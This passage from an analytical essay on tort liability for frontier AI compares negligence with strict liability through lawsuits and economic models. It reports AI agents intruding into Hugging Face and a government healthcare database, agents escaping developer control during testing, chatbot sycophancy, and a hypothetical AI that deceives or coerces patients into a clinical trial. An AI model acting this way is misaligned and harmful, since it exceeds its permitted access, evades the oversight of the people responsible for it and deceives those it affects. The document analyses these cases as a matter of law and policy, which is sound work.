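The federal case could produce an earlier answer. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the suit by Soelberg's estate because it overlapped with the bank's suit. Courthouse News reports that Seeborg acknowledged the overlap but refused, and accused OpenAI of having "repeatedly misstat[ed] the law". The estate's suit also combines strict liability and negligence claims, so Seeborg may have to decide whether the estate can bring the strict liability claims at all.

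### Why the product question matters

If ChatGPT is purely a service, strict products liability is unavailable and the families must prove that OpenAI was careless. If it is a product, they can try to prove a defect instead. How much this helps them depends on the state's test for a defective design. Under a risk-utility test, proving a defect would take much the same evidence as proving carelessness, such as evidence about whether OpenAI could cheaply have made ChatGPT end dangerous conversations.

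California's rules make the classification more useful to plaintiffs. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the Raines argue that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. This argument would not require them to show what OpenAI's managers knew or how long they tested. Chatbots may be familiar enough for a California court to allow this consumer-expectations argument. The lawyers in the coordinated cases cite OpenAI's figure of more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. If the argument fails, the families can rely on the risk-utility test, where California's shift of the burden of proof to the defendant would help them.

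Conway's distinction between an app's design and its ideas will be hard to apply to these claims. A company can add an age check without changing what its model writes, but sycophancy comes from training and appears only in the model's words. OpenAI could call it expression, while the families could call it a design flaw that affects conversations on every subject. The families have the better argument, because they object to a general tendency that the company could have measured and reduced, not to a particular opinion. The difficulty mostly goes away when a model causes harm by deleting files or transferring money, because those are actions.

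Settlements delay an answer from the courts. Conway was a federal trial judge applying Florida law, so her order does not bind other courts, and the settlement ended any chance that an appeals court would review it. A developer that fears an unfavorable precedent also has a reason to settle the strongest cases against it, which leaves courts to rule on weaker ones.

### A ruling on a developer's care

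One court has ruled on whether a chatbot developer was negligent. *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) arose after a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit and the answer included a made-up accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money from a gun-rights group. The journalist soon found that the accusation was false and did not publish it. Walters sued for defamation, which requires proof of at least negligence, and a Georgia trial court gave judgment for OpenAI without a jury trial.

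The judge gave several reasons, including ChatGPT's warnings about errors and Walters' lack of any recoverable loss. On negligence, she found that he had offered no evidence of what a reasonable company in OpenAI's position would have done differently, whereas OpenAI had shown that it worked to reduce errors. Walters argued that releasing a system known to make false statements was careless, but the judge replied that accepting this argument would amount to strict liability.

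The judge's reasoning in Walters's case shows the practical difference between the standards better than any of the pending suits. Everyone agreed that the model had malfunctioned, but that was not enough to prove negligence. A malfunction inference might have helped Walters with this problem, but not with the other obstacles to the claim. The decision is a weak precedent for physical injury cases because defamation has its own rules to protect speech and other courts need not follow a Georgia trial judge.

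### Suits over intrusions by AI agents

The 2026 intrusions have led to at least three lawsuits, none of which relies mainly on ordinary negligence or strict products liability. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on September 29 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The claim rests on a California computer crime law covering anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a system or causes someone else to access it (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

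This standard is harder to meet than negligence because it requires knowledge. OpenAI could argue that it never knew its agents were entering Hugging Face's systems. The nonprofit alleges that the company knew its agents were running amok without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, but a court might require knowledge of the particular intrusion. The nonprofit also cites a California statute, in force since January 2026, that bars developers from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The statute does not make developers strictly liable, because the claimant must still prove every element of the underlying claim.

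On November 12 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Their complaint, Platkin LLP's *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic* (2026), lists intrusions including unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database. It seeks an injunction, not damages. Private claimants under this law must have lost money or property themselves, which may be hard to show for groups that nobody hacked. However, the California Supreme Court has accepted staff time that an organization diverted to fighting the challenged practice as such a loss.

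California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, does not face that obstacle. His suit against OpenAI, filed on November 16 (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*), seeks civil penalties and court orders under the same law and a statute on ending public nuisances. The complaint, *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, is not a negligence claim, but much of it could serve as one. Bonta alleges that the attack was foreseeable, that OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment against its own policies, and that it missed signs of escape in the preceding weeks. He also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court accepted these allegations, Hugging Face could use the same evidence to argue breach in a suit for its own losses.

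No published decision in these suits appears to set the standard of liability for an autonomous intrusion. Even if Bonta wins, the court might not set one, because it could order OpenAI to change its testing without deciding what the company owes the businesses whose systems its agents entered.

### Harm to people who never used the model

In most of the chatbot cases, the injured person was a user, so the developer had some relationship with them and a record of what they wrote. According to her estate, Suzanne Adams was not a user. Neither is the claimant in Edelson PC's *Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), who says that a ChatGPT user harassed her. Besides negligence and strict liability, she pleads negligent entrustment, the rule that makes someone liable for lending a car to a driver they know is drunk. This theory could apply to a developer that keeps serving a customer after clear signs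 of danger, but it is of little use against one that had no reason to suspect the customer.

The case closest to mass harm is in Florida, where a woman is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people and wounded several others. She alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Conway's broad view of duty helps the claimant because it requires only a foreseeable general risk, but her reasoning concerned danger to the app's own user. If the court requires a developer to have foreseen a particular crime, people injured by a stranger's misuse of a model will rarely be able to prove negligence.

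Even this case concerns a few victims and one gunman whose conversations the company could review. No court has yet considered a claim that a frontier model helped cause a pandemic or disable a power grid. Such a case might involve thousands of claimants and no clear record of the model's part in the harm.

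## Which standard gives the better incentive to invest in safety, in theory?

A developer decides how much to spend on safety before any accident, when it can only estimate what a court might later make it pay. Economists have studied such decisions since the 1970s, and most start from a model by the economist and law professor Steven Shavell. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell 1980) separates two choices a firm makes: its care level, which is how carefully it does something, and its activity level, which is how much of it the firm does, if any.

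### Why both rules can lead to the same care

Suppose a firm spends x on care. An accident that causes harm H then happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. Society bears both the cost of the care and the expected harm, so the best level of care, x*, is the one that minimizes

x + p(x)H

In the simplest version, the firm cares only about its expected costs and can pay in full, and courts make no mistakes.

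Suppose a developer's model could cause $100 million of harm. The developer can do nothing, spend $3 million on testing, or spend $8 million on more thorough testing. The court knows these figures and requires the $3 million precaution.

| Spending on care | Risk of the accident | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Firm's cost under negligence | Firm's cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
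| None | 10% | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| $3 million | 4% | $4 million | $7 million | $3 million | $7 million |
| $8 million | 3% | $3 million | $11 million | $8 million | $11 million |

The first $3 million prevents $6 million of expected harm, while the next $5 million prevents only $1 million more. The $3 million precaution is therefore best for society.

Under strict liability, the firm pays for its precautions and for all the harm. Its costs are the same as society's, so it chooses the $3 million precaution. Under negligence, it also spends $3 million. Spending more gains it nothing, because it already avoids liability, and spending less makes it liable. In general, a firm that spends less than x* expects to pay x + p(x)H, which is at least x* + p(x*)H and therefore more than x* alone. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) credits John Brown with the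 first proof, in 1973, that both rules produce the best level of care.

In this model, strict liability makes companies no more careful than negligence does, although people often assume it must because it is harsher. A strictly liable firm would still reject the $8 million precaution because paying for the occasional accident is cheaper. The two rules differ only in who bears the remaining $4 million of expected harm, which falls on the firm under strict liability and on the victims under negligence.

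### Whether to release at all

That $4 million does affect the firm's decision to release the model. Suppose release is worth $5 million to the firm and nothing to anyone else. Under negligence, the firm spends $3 million on care and comes out $2 million ahead, so it releases the model. But the release costs society $7 million, which is $2 million more than it is worth. Under strict liability, the firm would bear the whole $7 million, so it would not release the model.

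Shavell states the point more generally. Suppose a firm does something z times and gains b(z) from it. For a frontier developer, z could be the number of models it releases, customers it serves or risky tests it runs. The best z for society maximizes b(z) − z(x + p(x)H), and a strictly liable firm maximizes the same expression. Under negligence, a careful firm maximizes b(z) − zx*, which leaves out the expected harm. With the figures above, it would keep releasing models until the next one was worth only $3 million to it, although society would want it to stop at $7 million.

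Strict liability can also reduce risky activity by raising prices. In Shavell's example of taxi drivers, fares under negligence do not cover the harm that careful drivers still do to pedestrians, so people take too many taxi rides. Under strict liability, fares rise and people take fewer rides. An AI developer that had to pay for harm to people other than its customers would also have to charge its customers more.

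How much this matters depends on how much risk remains after the firm has taken due care. The two rules would lead to almost the same number of releases if testing removed nearly all the danger, but the difference could be large if nobody can yet make frontier models reliably safe.

### Benefits to other people

Now suppose the same release also gives $4 million of benefit to people who do not pay for it, such as researchers who build on the model. The release is worth $9 million in total and costs $7 million, so society would gain from it. The firm still withholds the model under strict liability, because it compares only its own $5 million with the $7 million cost, but it releases the model under negligence.

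Negligence leads to the right result by luck, because the $4 million of harm that the firm doesn't pay for happens to equal the externalized benefit. If other people gained only $1 million, the firm would still go ahead under negligence, even though the release would cost $7 million and be worth only $6 million in total.

In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018), Shavell accepts that neither rule alone is ideal when an activity benefits outsiders. He proposes combining strict liability with a subsidy equal to the outside benefit. A $4 million subsidy would raise the firm's gain to $9 million, and the firm would release the model. A $1 million subsidy would raise the gain to only $6 million, and the firm would not release it. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes the same combination for AI, with grants, tax credits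 and prizes for the kinds of development that benefit others. He regards excusing developers from paying for harm as a badly targeted subsidy. The example supports his view, since the amount a careful firm saves under negligence depends on how much harm it does, not how much it benefits others.

Keith Hylton argued in 2008 that externalized benefits matter to the choice between the two rules, and Ramakrishnan builds on his work to defend negligence. A strictly liable firm bears all of an activity's costs but receives only some of its benefits. Ramakrishnan adds his own objection that subsidies cannot target single model behaviors. Developers can now largely control how freely a model answers a particular kind of question, such as what dose of a common medicine is safe.

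Suppose that answering such questions is worth $3 million a year to the public, earns the developer an extra $200,000, and causes $1 million of expected harm because a few people use the answers to hurt themselves. A strictly liable developer loses $800,000 by answering, so it trains the model to refuse. Even a $500 million subsidy for AI development would not change this, because the developer would receive it either way. Only a payment tied to those particular answers would work, and Ramakrishnan doubts that a legislature will create such a detailed subsidy or that officials would have the expertise to run it. Under negligence, the developer can answer without paying for the harm if a court would find answering reasonable.

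Ramakrishnan is right about general subsidies, but negligence requires much of the same information. To decide whether answering was reasonable, a court would have to compare the $3 million with the $1 million, just as a subsidy office would. The court's task is easier in one respect, because it only has to consider behaviors that lead to lawsuits. Ramakrishnan also points out that judges can protect a whole class of useful behavior by ruling that the developer owed no duty. He concedes that without such rulings, legal costs and mistaken verdicts could make developers too cautious under negligence as well.

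The two sides also disagree about how large the outside benefits are, though neither Ramakrishnan nor Weil (2024) offers a measurement. Ramakrishnan compares foundation models with the internet and expects them to benefit many people who do not pay for them. He adds that liability has probably driven some vaccines off the market even though they did far more good than harm. In *The limits of liability*, Weil writes that developers and their customers capture most of the benefits of more capable AI, while third parties bear most of the risk.

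Shavell notes that larger outside harms favor strict liability and larger outside benefits favor negligence, so the better standard may vary from one model behavior to another. Medical answers may be worth far more to the public than the developer can charge for them. A model's help in designing a new pathogen could do enormous harm, and few people have a legitimate use for it. Hacking skill is a harder case because, as Ramakrishnan points out, an openly released model might help defenders more than attackers.

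### Failures that no known precaution would prevent

Weil's main objection to negligence is that courts ask too narrow a question. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, they consider whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) expects courts to treat AI the same way, by checking whether a company used well-established safety methods and not whether it should have built such a system. In a July 2026 paper that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that some failures come from behavior that current science cannot predict or prevent, so the claimant cannot point to a missing precaution that would have helped.

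Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model can itself be the careless act. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that if people could not play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there. Ramakrishnan also doubts that a jury would sympathize with a company that released a dangerous model and then said it could not control it. He has found no case in which a developer tried that defense.

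In the example, a court could apply Hand's formula to the release itself. If the firm didn't release the model, it would give up $5 million but save the $3 million cost of care, so the burden (B) is $2 million. The expected harm (P × L) is 4 percent of $100 million, or $4 million. The burden is less than the expected harm, so the release is a breach. If the release also gives other people $4 million of benefit, the burden of not releasing the model rises to $6 million and the release is reasonable. A negligence court that examined the decision to release would therefore reach the right result in both cases, without any subsidy.

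To decide whether releasing a model was negligent, however, a court would need to know what the model was worth to the firm and to everyone else, and how much risk remained after testing. Judges seldom attempt this. Shavell cites a comment in the Third Restatement that negligence claims directed at a defendant's entire activity are uncommon. When the plaintiff in *Walters v. OpenAI* claimed that releasing ChatGPT was itself negligent, the judge equated the claim with strict liability, which gives Weil's prediction some support. Ramakrishnan is right that the law allows courts to find a release negligent, and they may well do so after a shocking accident, but they are much less likely to decide that a developer had too many customers or ran too many internal tests.

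The choice of rule also affects research into new safety methods. Suppose a $1 million project has an even chance of finding a technique that costs nothing to use and would cut the remaining risk from 4 percent to 1 percent. Success would prevent $3 million of expected harm, so the project is worth $1.5 million on average, and a strictly liable firm would fund it. Under negligence, a firm that already meets the standard doesn't pay for the remaining harm, so it gains nothing from the research. Weil therefore argues that only strict liability rewards developers for going beyond established practice.

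This is one of his best arguments, but it needs two qualifications. Negligence law does require some investigation, since manufacturers have a duty under cases such as *Borel* to test their own products. And even a strictly liable developer will do too little research if competitors can copy a new technique for free, because the developer pays the whole cost and receives only part of the benefit. Weil accepts this and would add prizes or public funding for safety research.

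### When courts make mistakes

The proof that both rules produce the same care assumes that the court sets the right standard. Shavell describes several ways it might not. A court may misjudge what a precaution costs or how well it works, or be wrong about what the firm did. It may also overlook some kinds of care, because it has never heard of a certain test or cannot observe how attentively people worked. If a firm expects the court to overlook a precaution, negligence gives it no reason to take that precaution. Under strict liability, the firm would still take the precaution if it cost less than the harm it prevented.

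Different mistakes about the standard have different effects. If the court wrongly thinks that the developer in the example need not test at all, the developer will not test, and society's total cost will rise from $7 million to $10 million. If the court wrongly demands the $8 million precaution, the standard will work like strict liability. The developer will prefer to spend $3 million and pay for any accident, because the total expected cost of $7 million is less than the cost of complying.

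Often the firm does not know how much care a jury will require. Richard Craswell and John Calfee found in two papers, published in 1984 and 1986, that this uncertainty has two opposite effects. It weakens the incentive to take care because a careless firm may escape liability, but it also strengthens the incentive because a little more care lowers the chance of being found liable. Moderate uncertainty tends to produce too much care, and great uncertainty too little.

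To illustrate the first case, suppose the firm could also spend $4 million to cut the risk to 3.5 percent. That is slightly too much care, because the extra $1 million prevents only $500,000 of expected harm. Suppose also that a jury would certainly find the firm negligent if it spent nothing, but would do so 40 percent of the time if it spent $3 million and only 10 percent of the time if it spent $4 million.

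expected cost at $3 million = 3 + (0.4 × 4) = $4.6 million

expected cost at $4 million = 4 + (0.1 × 3.5) = $4.35 million

The firm spends the extra million to protect itself from the jury. Now suppose juries are so unpredictable that they find a firm liable 40 percent of the time if it did nothing and 30 percent of the time if it spent at least $3 million. On average, doing nothing costs the firm $4 million, while spending $3 million on safety costs it $4.2 million in total, so it does nothing.

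Frontier AI could easily fall into the second case. In *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Kevin Frazier complains that state bills use terms such as "unreasonable risk" without agreement on what they mean, and that judges without technical training could end up shaping how AI develops. He concludes that it may be too early to rely heavily on tort law. Weil draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks strict liability is easier for courts to apply because they do not have to decide what reasonable care requires in a highly technical field.

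Strict liability still leaves some uncertainty. Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, point out that it usually covers only harm of a foreseeable type, and some AI systems may cause harm that nobody could have foreseen. Courts must also decide whether the model caused the harm, which can be difficult, and put a monetary value on it.

Mistakes in awarding damages can distort incentives more under strict liability than under negligence. Suppose courts award only $40 million for the $100 million harm, perhaps because they refuse to compensate purely economic losses. A strictly liable firm would then expect to pay $4 million if it did nothing and $4.6 million if it took the $3 million precaution, so it would do nothing. Under a clear negligence standard, doing nothing would still cost $4 million but taking the precaution would cost $3 million,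 so the firm would take it. The arithmetic is the same if courts award full damages but victims can trace the harm to the model in only 40 percent of cases. The incentive is similarly weaker for a firm that doesn't have enough money to pay in full.

Strict liability is therefore the safer choice when courts can measure harm but cannot judge precautions, while negligence is safer when courts can identify the right precaution but victims will recover only part of their losses. With frontier AI, courts may have trouble both measuring harm and judging precautions.

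### When users and victims can also take care

Potential victims can also prevent accidents. A hospital can back up its records and limit the files a model can access. If the developer had to pay whenever a model deleted records, whatever the hospital did, the hospital would have less reason to take these precautions. Courts can deal with this by reducing or refusing damages when victims are careless.

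This defense works only for precautions a court examines. A judge would probably notice that the hospital had no backups, but would be less likely to ask whether the hospital had connected the model to more systems than it needed. Under negligence, the hospital bears its own losses when the developer has been careful, so it has a reason to consider both precautions.

Shavell proved that no liability rule based only on the harm and on how careful each side was can lead both sides to choose the right level of activity. The developer and the hospital would each have to bear the whole loss, and a payment from one to the other cannot make both do so. In principle, the state could by collecting the damages itself and leaving the victims uncompensated, but few people would consider that fair.

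The choice therefore depends partly on whose behavior matters more, and Shavell thinks the injurer's usually does. A blasting company has to choose and train its staff, study the rock, place the charges and warn the neighbors, while the neighbors can do little except keep away. People also have strong reasons to avoid being hurt, regardless of compensation, though he admits this does not apply when only property is at risk. The hospital's records are such a case, and the hospital's own precautions could prevent much of the loss, so the argument for negligence is fairly strong there. The victims of a pandemic or a power failure could do almost nothing to make the developer's model safer, which favors strict liability.

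Customers can also influence developers through what they buy. Shavell shows that if customers knew exactly how risky each seller's product was, they would pay less for dangerous products, and sellers would take proper care even without liability. If customers know only the average risk, a careful seller cannot charge more for its care, so liability is necessary, but either negligence or strict liability is sufficient. If customers underestimate the risk, as people who confide in chatbots may well do, they buy too much under negligence, while strict liability puts the cost of accidents into the price.

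Strict liability, too, can fail to discourage excessive use. In Shavell's example, the owner of a power mower has no financial reason to mow less often if the manufacturer pays for every injury. A chatbot subscription with a flat monthly fee raises the same problem. Money also cannot compensate a user who dies, so a higher price does not fully correct the choices of someone who underestimates a fatal risk.

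### Several companies in a chain

For many AI products, one company trains the model, another adapts it and a third uses it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's analysis to this chain and warns that any company that can reduce the harm but never has to pay for it will invest too little in doing so. In its example, a human supervisor who approves an AI system's last step may be liable for an error, while the designer of the memory component that caused the error is not.

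Companies in a chain can also shift liability by contract. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) includes a formal model in which a provider sells access to an AI model to firms that build products on it. In the version where the provider is liable for accidents, it charges by the token (a small unit of text), and its safety-related costs follow a linear formula. The provider bargains with each firm over the fee and how much that firm will invest in safety.

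Making the provider liable has two opposite effects on its investment in safety. Accidents cost the provider more, which gives it more reason to invest, but liability also reduces its profit on each sale, which gives it less. Which effect is larger depends on the nature of the safety costs. In one case, investment and profits do not change, because the provider recovers the cost of its liability through higher access fees.

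This last result resembles Shavell's finding about well-informed customers. When companies understand a risk and can bargain over it, it may not matter much which of them the law holds liable. The result does not apply to bystanders, who have no contract with anyone in the chain. The model also treats liability as an added cost and has no standard of reasonable care, so it cannot show whether negligence or strict liability works better.

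*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a model in which developers and the companies that fine-tune their systems each choose how much to invest in safety and in performance. It finds that weak regulation can make the final product less safe. The paper studies regulation, not liability, but it gives a reason to doubt that a small increase in legal pressure on one company will always make the product safer.

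### Races between developers

Shavell's basic model leaves out competition to release a product first. Suppose two developers are competing for a $10 million contract, and each can take the $3 million precaution, which delays its release. If only one firm skips the precaution, it wins the contract. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance. Skipping the precaution therefore adds $5 million to a firm's expected revenue, whatever its rival does.

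Under strict liability, skipping the precaution raises a firm's other costs by only $3 million, from $7 million to $10 million. Both firms therefore skip it, though both would be better off if neither did. Under negligence, skipping it raises those costs by $7 million, from $3 million to $10 million, so both firms take the precaution. Negligence gives the better incentive here because a firm that meets the standard pays for none of the remaining harm.

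This advantage disappears if the contract is worth more than $14 million, or if juries are too unpredictable for the firms to know what the standard requires. It also depends on courts rejecting the excuse that testing would have lost the firm a contract. Strict liability might keep some firms out of the race by making entry more expensive.

The Raines accuse OpenAI of racing Google in this way, and Ramakrishnan notes that several other families have made similar allegations.

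Neither rule makes a developer pay for the competitive pressure it puts on other developers. In Weil's example, Meta publishes a model from which Chinese laboratories learn enough to approach the frontier. OpenAI then hurries to stay ahead and releases a system that causes harm. OpenAI might be liable, but no court would plausibly hold Meta responsible. Weil therefore suggests that governments may also need to coordinate internationally and exempt some agreements between developers from antitrust law.

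## What happens when the harm is larger than the developer can pay?

Economists' basic model of liability assumes that a company can pay for all the harm it does. But some accidents with frontier AI could cost more than any developer owns. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages that a court could award.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyzes how limited assets affect choices before an accident. Someone with $30,000 has no more reason to fear a $100,000 judgment than a $30,000 one, because either would take everything they have. They will therefore tend to spend too little on care, and they may take on activities they should leave alone. An electric company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because $100 million is the most it can lose.

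Shavell found that when a firm can't pay for all the harm it might cause, its incentive to take care weakens less under negligence than under strict liability, because a careful firm isn't liable under negligence. Ramakrishnan uses this result to defend negligence for frontier AI, where a single accident could bankrupt even the richest developers.

### A $200 billion accident

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The developer can choose among three safety regimes, and if it does nothing, the risk of catastrophe is 2 percent. The table assumes that spending on safety does not reduce the assets a court could take, and that courts apply the negligence standard perfectly.

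| Spending on safety | Risk | Total cost to society | Firm's cost under strict liability | Under negligence, if courts require $50 million | Under negligence, if courts require $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million | $50 million | $75 million |
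| $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million | $200 million | $200 million |

A strictly liable firm multiplies the probability of harm by the $5 billion it could lose, not by the full $200 billion of harm. So it minimizes its own costs by choosing the $10 million regime, even though the $200 million regime would minimize the total cost to society.

Negligence does better if courts require the $50 million regime. The firm then complies, because the cheapest way of ignoring the standard would cost it $60 million. Under Hand's formula, however, courts should require the $200 million regime, since the last $150 million of spending prevents $800 million of expected harm. If they do, the firm ignores the standard and spends only $10 million on safety, so in this example courts get more safety by setting the standard below the level the formula recommends.

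Ramakrishnan is right that negligence gives this firm a significant incentive to adopt the $50 million regime, depending on how closely it expects the court's standard to follow the reduction in risk. He says the same of the $200 million regime, but no court standard could make the incentive strong enough, because a firm that spends $10 million never expects to lose more than $60 million in total.

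A richer firm would behave differently. If A stands for its assets in millions of dollars, it chooses the safest regime when

negligence: 200 < 50 + 0.005A, so A is more than $30 billion

strict liability: 200 + 0.001A < 50 + 0.005A, so A is more than $37.5 billion

The claim that negligence works better near insolvency therefore holds only for narrow ranges of firm wealth. If courts require the $200 million regime, negligence produces more care than strict liability only when the firm has between $30 billion and $37.5 billion. If they require the $50 million regime, it does so only when the firm has between $4 billion and $8 billion, a range that includes Ramakrishnan's firm. Above $37.5 billion, strict liability produces more care than negligence with the $50 million standard, because the firm adopts the safest regime without a court requiring it.

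Shavell's result also depends on treating care as effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that if care costs money, strict liability can produce more care than negligence. A likely reason is that a firm facing ruin would lose the money anyway if the accident happened. In Ramakrishnan's example, this changes the firm's expected costs by less than $1 million, because even the most expensive regime costs little compared with $5 billion.

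His argument is stronger for precautions that make a disaster smaller rather than less likely. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways, each with a 1 percent risk of disaster. The disaster would do $1 trillion of harm after the safer release and $5 trillion after the more profitable one. Under strict liability, the developer would lose everything in either disaster, so it would choose the more profitable release. Under negligence, it might avoid liability by choosing the safer release, but only if a court would consider that release reasonable, which is doubtful when the expected harm is still $10 billion.

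Ramakrishnan also expects company lawyers to have more influence under negligence than under strict liability, because only under negligence could they tell managers that following the best testing practices might save the company from ruin.

### How much could today's developers pay?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law would work better than new safety rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Relying on liability law works only if developers have enough to lose.

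In Ramakrishnan's example, the largest developers have enough money that either rule would lead them to choose the safest regime. He cites a Bloomberg report from April 2026 that big American technology companies would spend more than $700 billion on AI that year. Companies that can spend on this scale are well past the $37.5 billion threshold, but a startup with a few billion dollars is below it and would not choose the safest regime.

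The thresholds would be much higher for more expensive precautions against larger disasters. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and warns that someone might use AI to spread a worse virus. Suppose a developer could cut the risk of a $16 trillion pandemic from 0.1 percent to 0.01 percent by spending $8 billion instead of $200 million. The extra $7.8 billion would prevent $14.4 billion of expected harm, so it would be worth spending for society. But the developer would need about $7.8 trillion in assets to find it worthwhile under negligence, or about $8.7 trillion under strict liability, and no AI developer owns that much.

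Victims may also be unable to collect from a parent company. American law usually protects shareholders, including parent companies, from a subsidiary's debts, so a rich company could put its most dangerous work in a subsidiary with few assets. Shavell suggests extending liability to parties who control the injurer and have assets of their own. This would stop the largest companies from escaping liability this way, but it would not help when the developer is independent or when the harm is more than the parent can pay for.

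### Punitive damages in smaller cases

In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil proposes that courts make developers pay for catastrophic risks by adding punitive damages, which are sums beyond compensation, when a smaller accident reveals such a risk. His reason is that nobody can sue after human extinction, and even a lesser catastrophe could bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy.

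His example in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* is an AI system that runs a clinical trial. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. The system has shown that it will deceive people to reach a goal, and a more capable system with the same fault might have done something much worse. Weil calculates each patient's share of the punitive damages as

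N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm for which no court could collect damages. CP is the patient's own compensation and CT is the total for everyone with a claim. E is elasticity, a measure of how much precautions that would have protected the patient would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. If they would have halved both risks, the elasticity is 1. If they would have halved the patient's risk but cut the catastrophic risk by only a tenth, it is 0.2. EP is the elasticity for this patient and EA is the average for all claims.

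Suppose Ramakrishnan's $5 billion developer ran this trial under the $10 million safety regime. In a $200 billion catastrophe, the developer could not pay $195 billion of the damages. The risk is 1 percent, so N would be $1.95 billion. If ten patients suffered equal injuries and the elasticities were equal, each would receive $195 million in punitive damages. Under the $200 million regime, N would be $195 million and each patient would receive $19.5 million.

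If such a lawsuit were certain to come before any catastrophe, a strictly liable firm would face the same costs as society, leaving out the patients' ordinary compensation. It would expect to pay $2.01 billion with the $10 million regime and $400 million with the safer $200 million regime, so it would choose the safer one.

The result changes if a smaller accident has only a 1 in 10 chance of happening. The firm's expected costs are then $255 million with the $10 million regime, $172.5 million with the $50 million regime and $224.5 million with the $200 million regime, so it chooses the $50 million regime. A court could correct for this by making the award ten times larger, but the award would then be $19.5 billion, almost four times what the firm owns.

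This dependence on earlier accidents is the proposal's main weakness. Weil concedes that the proposal would not work well if developers expect such accidents to be rare. He also accepts that a developer might learn to prevent the small accidents without doing much about the catastrophic risk, which is why he gives so much weight to the elasticities.

Estimating N is also very hard. Weil suggests that evaluators estimate the chance that a model could cause a particular catastrophe, and then the chance that it would do so if it could. Adding up the expected harm from each scenario would give a minimum figure. In his example, a model has a 1 in 1 million chance of causing human extinction, so its developer would pay a millionth of the value of what would be lost. At $10 million for each of 8 billion lives, that is $80 billion. If another expert put the risk at 1 in 1 billion, the figure would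 be $80 million, and no jury could tell from experience which expert was right.

Existing law is also an obstacle. Punitive damages require malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened, so he thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to adopt his plan. Even a statute might not be enough, because the US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If each patient's injuries were worth $1 million, Weil's formula would produce a punitive award 195 times the compensation.

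### Compulsory insurance

A legislature could instead require developers to carry enough insurance to pay for a catastrophe. The insurer would charge for the whole risk in advance, including the part that a developer with limited assets would otherwise ignore. Shavell showed that the effect on safety depends on what the insurer can observe.

Suppose Ramakrishnan's firm must buy $200 billion of coverage at a price equal to the expected harm. If the insurer can see which safety regime the firm uses, it charges $2 billion if the firm uses the $10 million regime and $200 million if it uses the $200 million regime. The firm therefore saves money by choosing the safest regime. If the insurer cannot tell the regimes apart, it charges the same premium whatever the firm does, so the firm has no financial reason to spend anything on safety. The risk then rises to 2 percent, and the insurer has to charge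 $4 billion. Without insurance, the firm would have spent $10 million on safety to protect its own assets.

The main objection to compulsory insurance is that insurers may struggle to judge how careful the insured party is. This is a serious problem for frontier AI. An insurer can check whether a building has sprinklers, but it would have much more trouble judging whether a developer had tested a model well, since developers themselves disagree about which tests matter.

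A simpler rule would require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets before they train or release dangerous models. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) objects that such requirements can keep out firms that ought to operate. His earlier article gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause millions of dollars of damage but whose expected harm is only $100,000. Its owner might gladly pay $100,000 for the right to operate but not have $2 million in assets.

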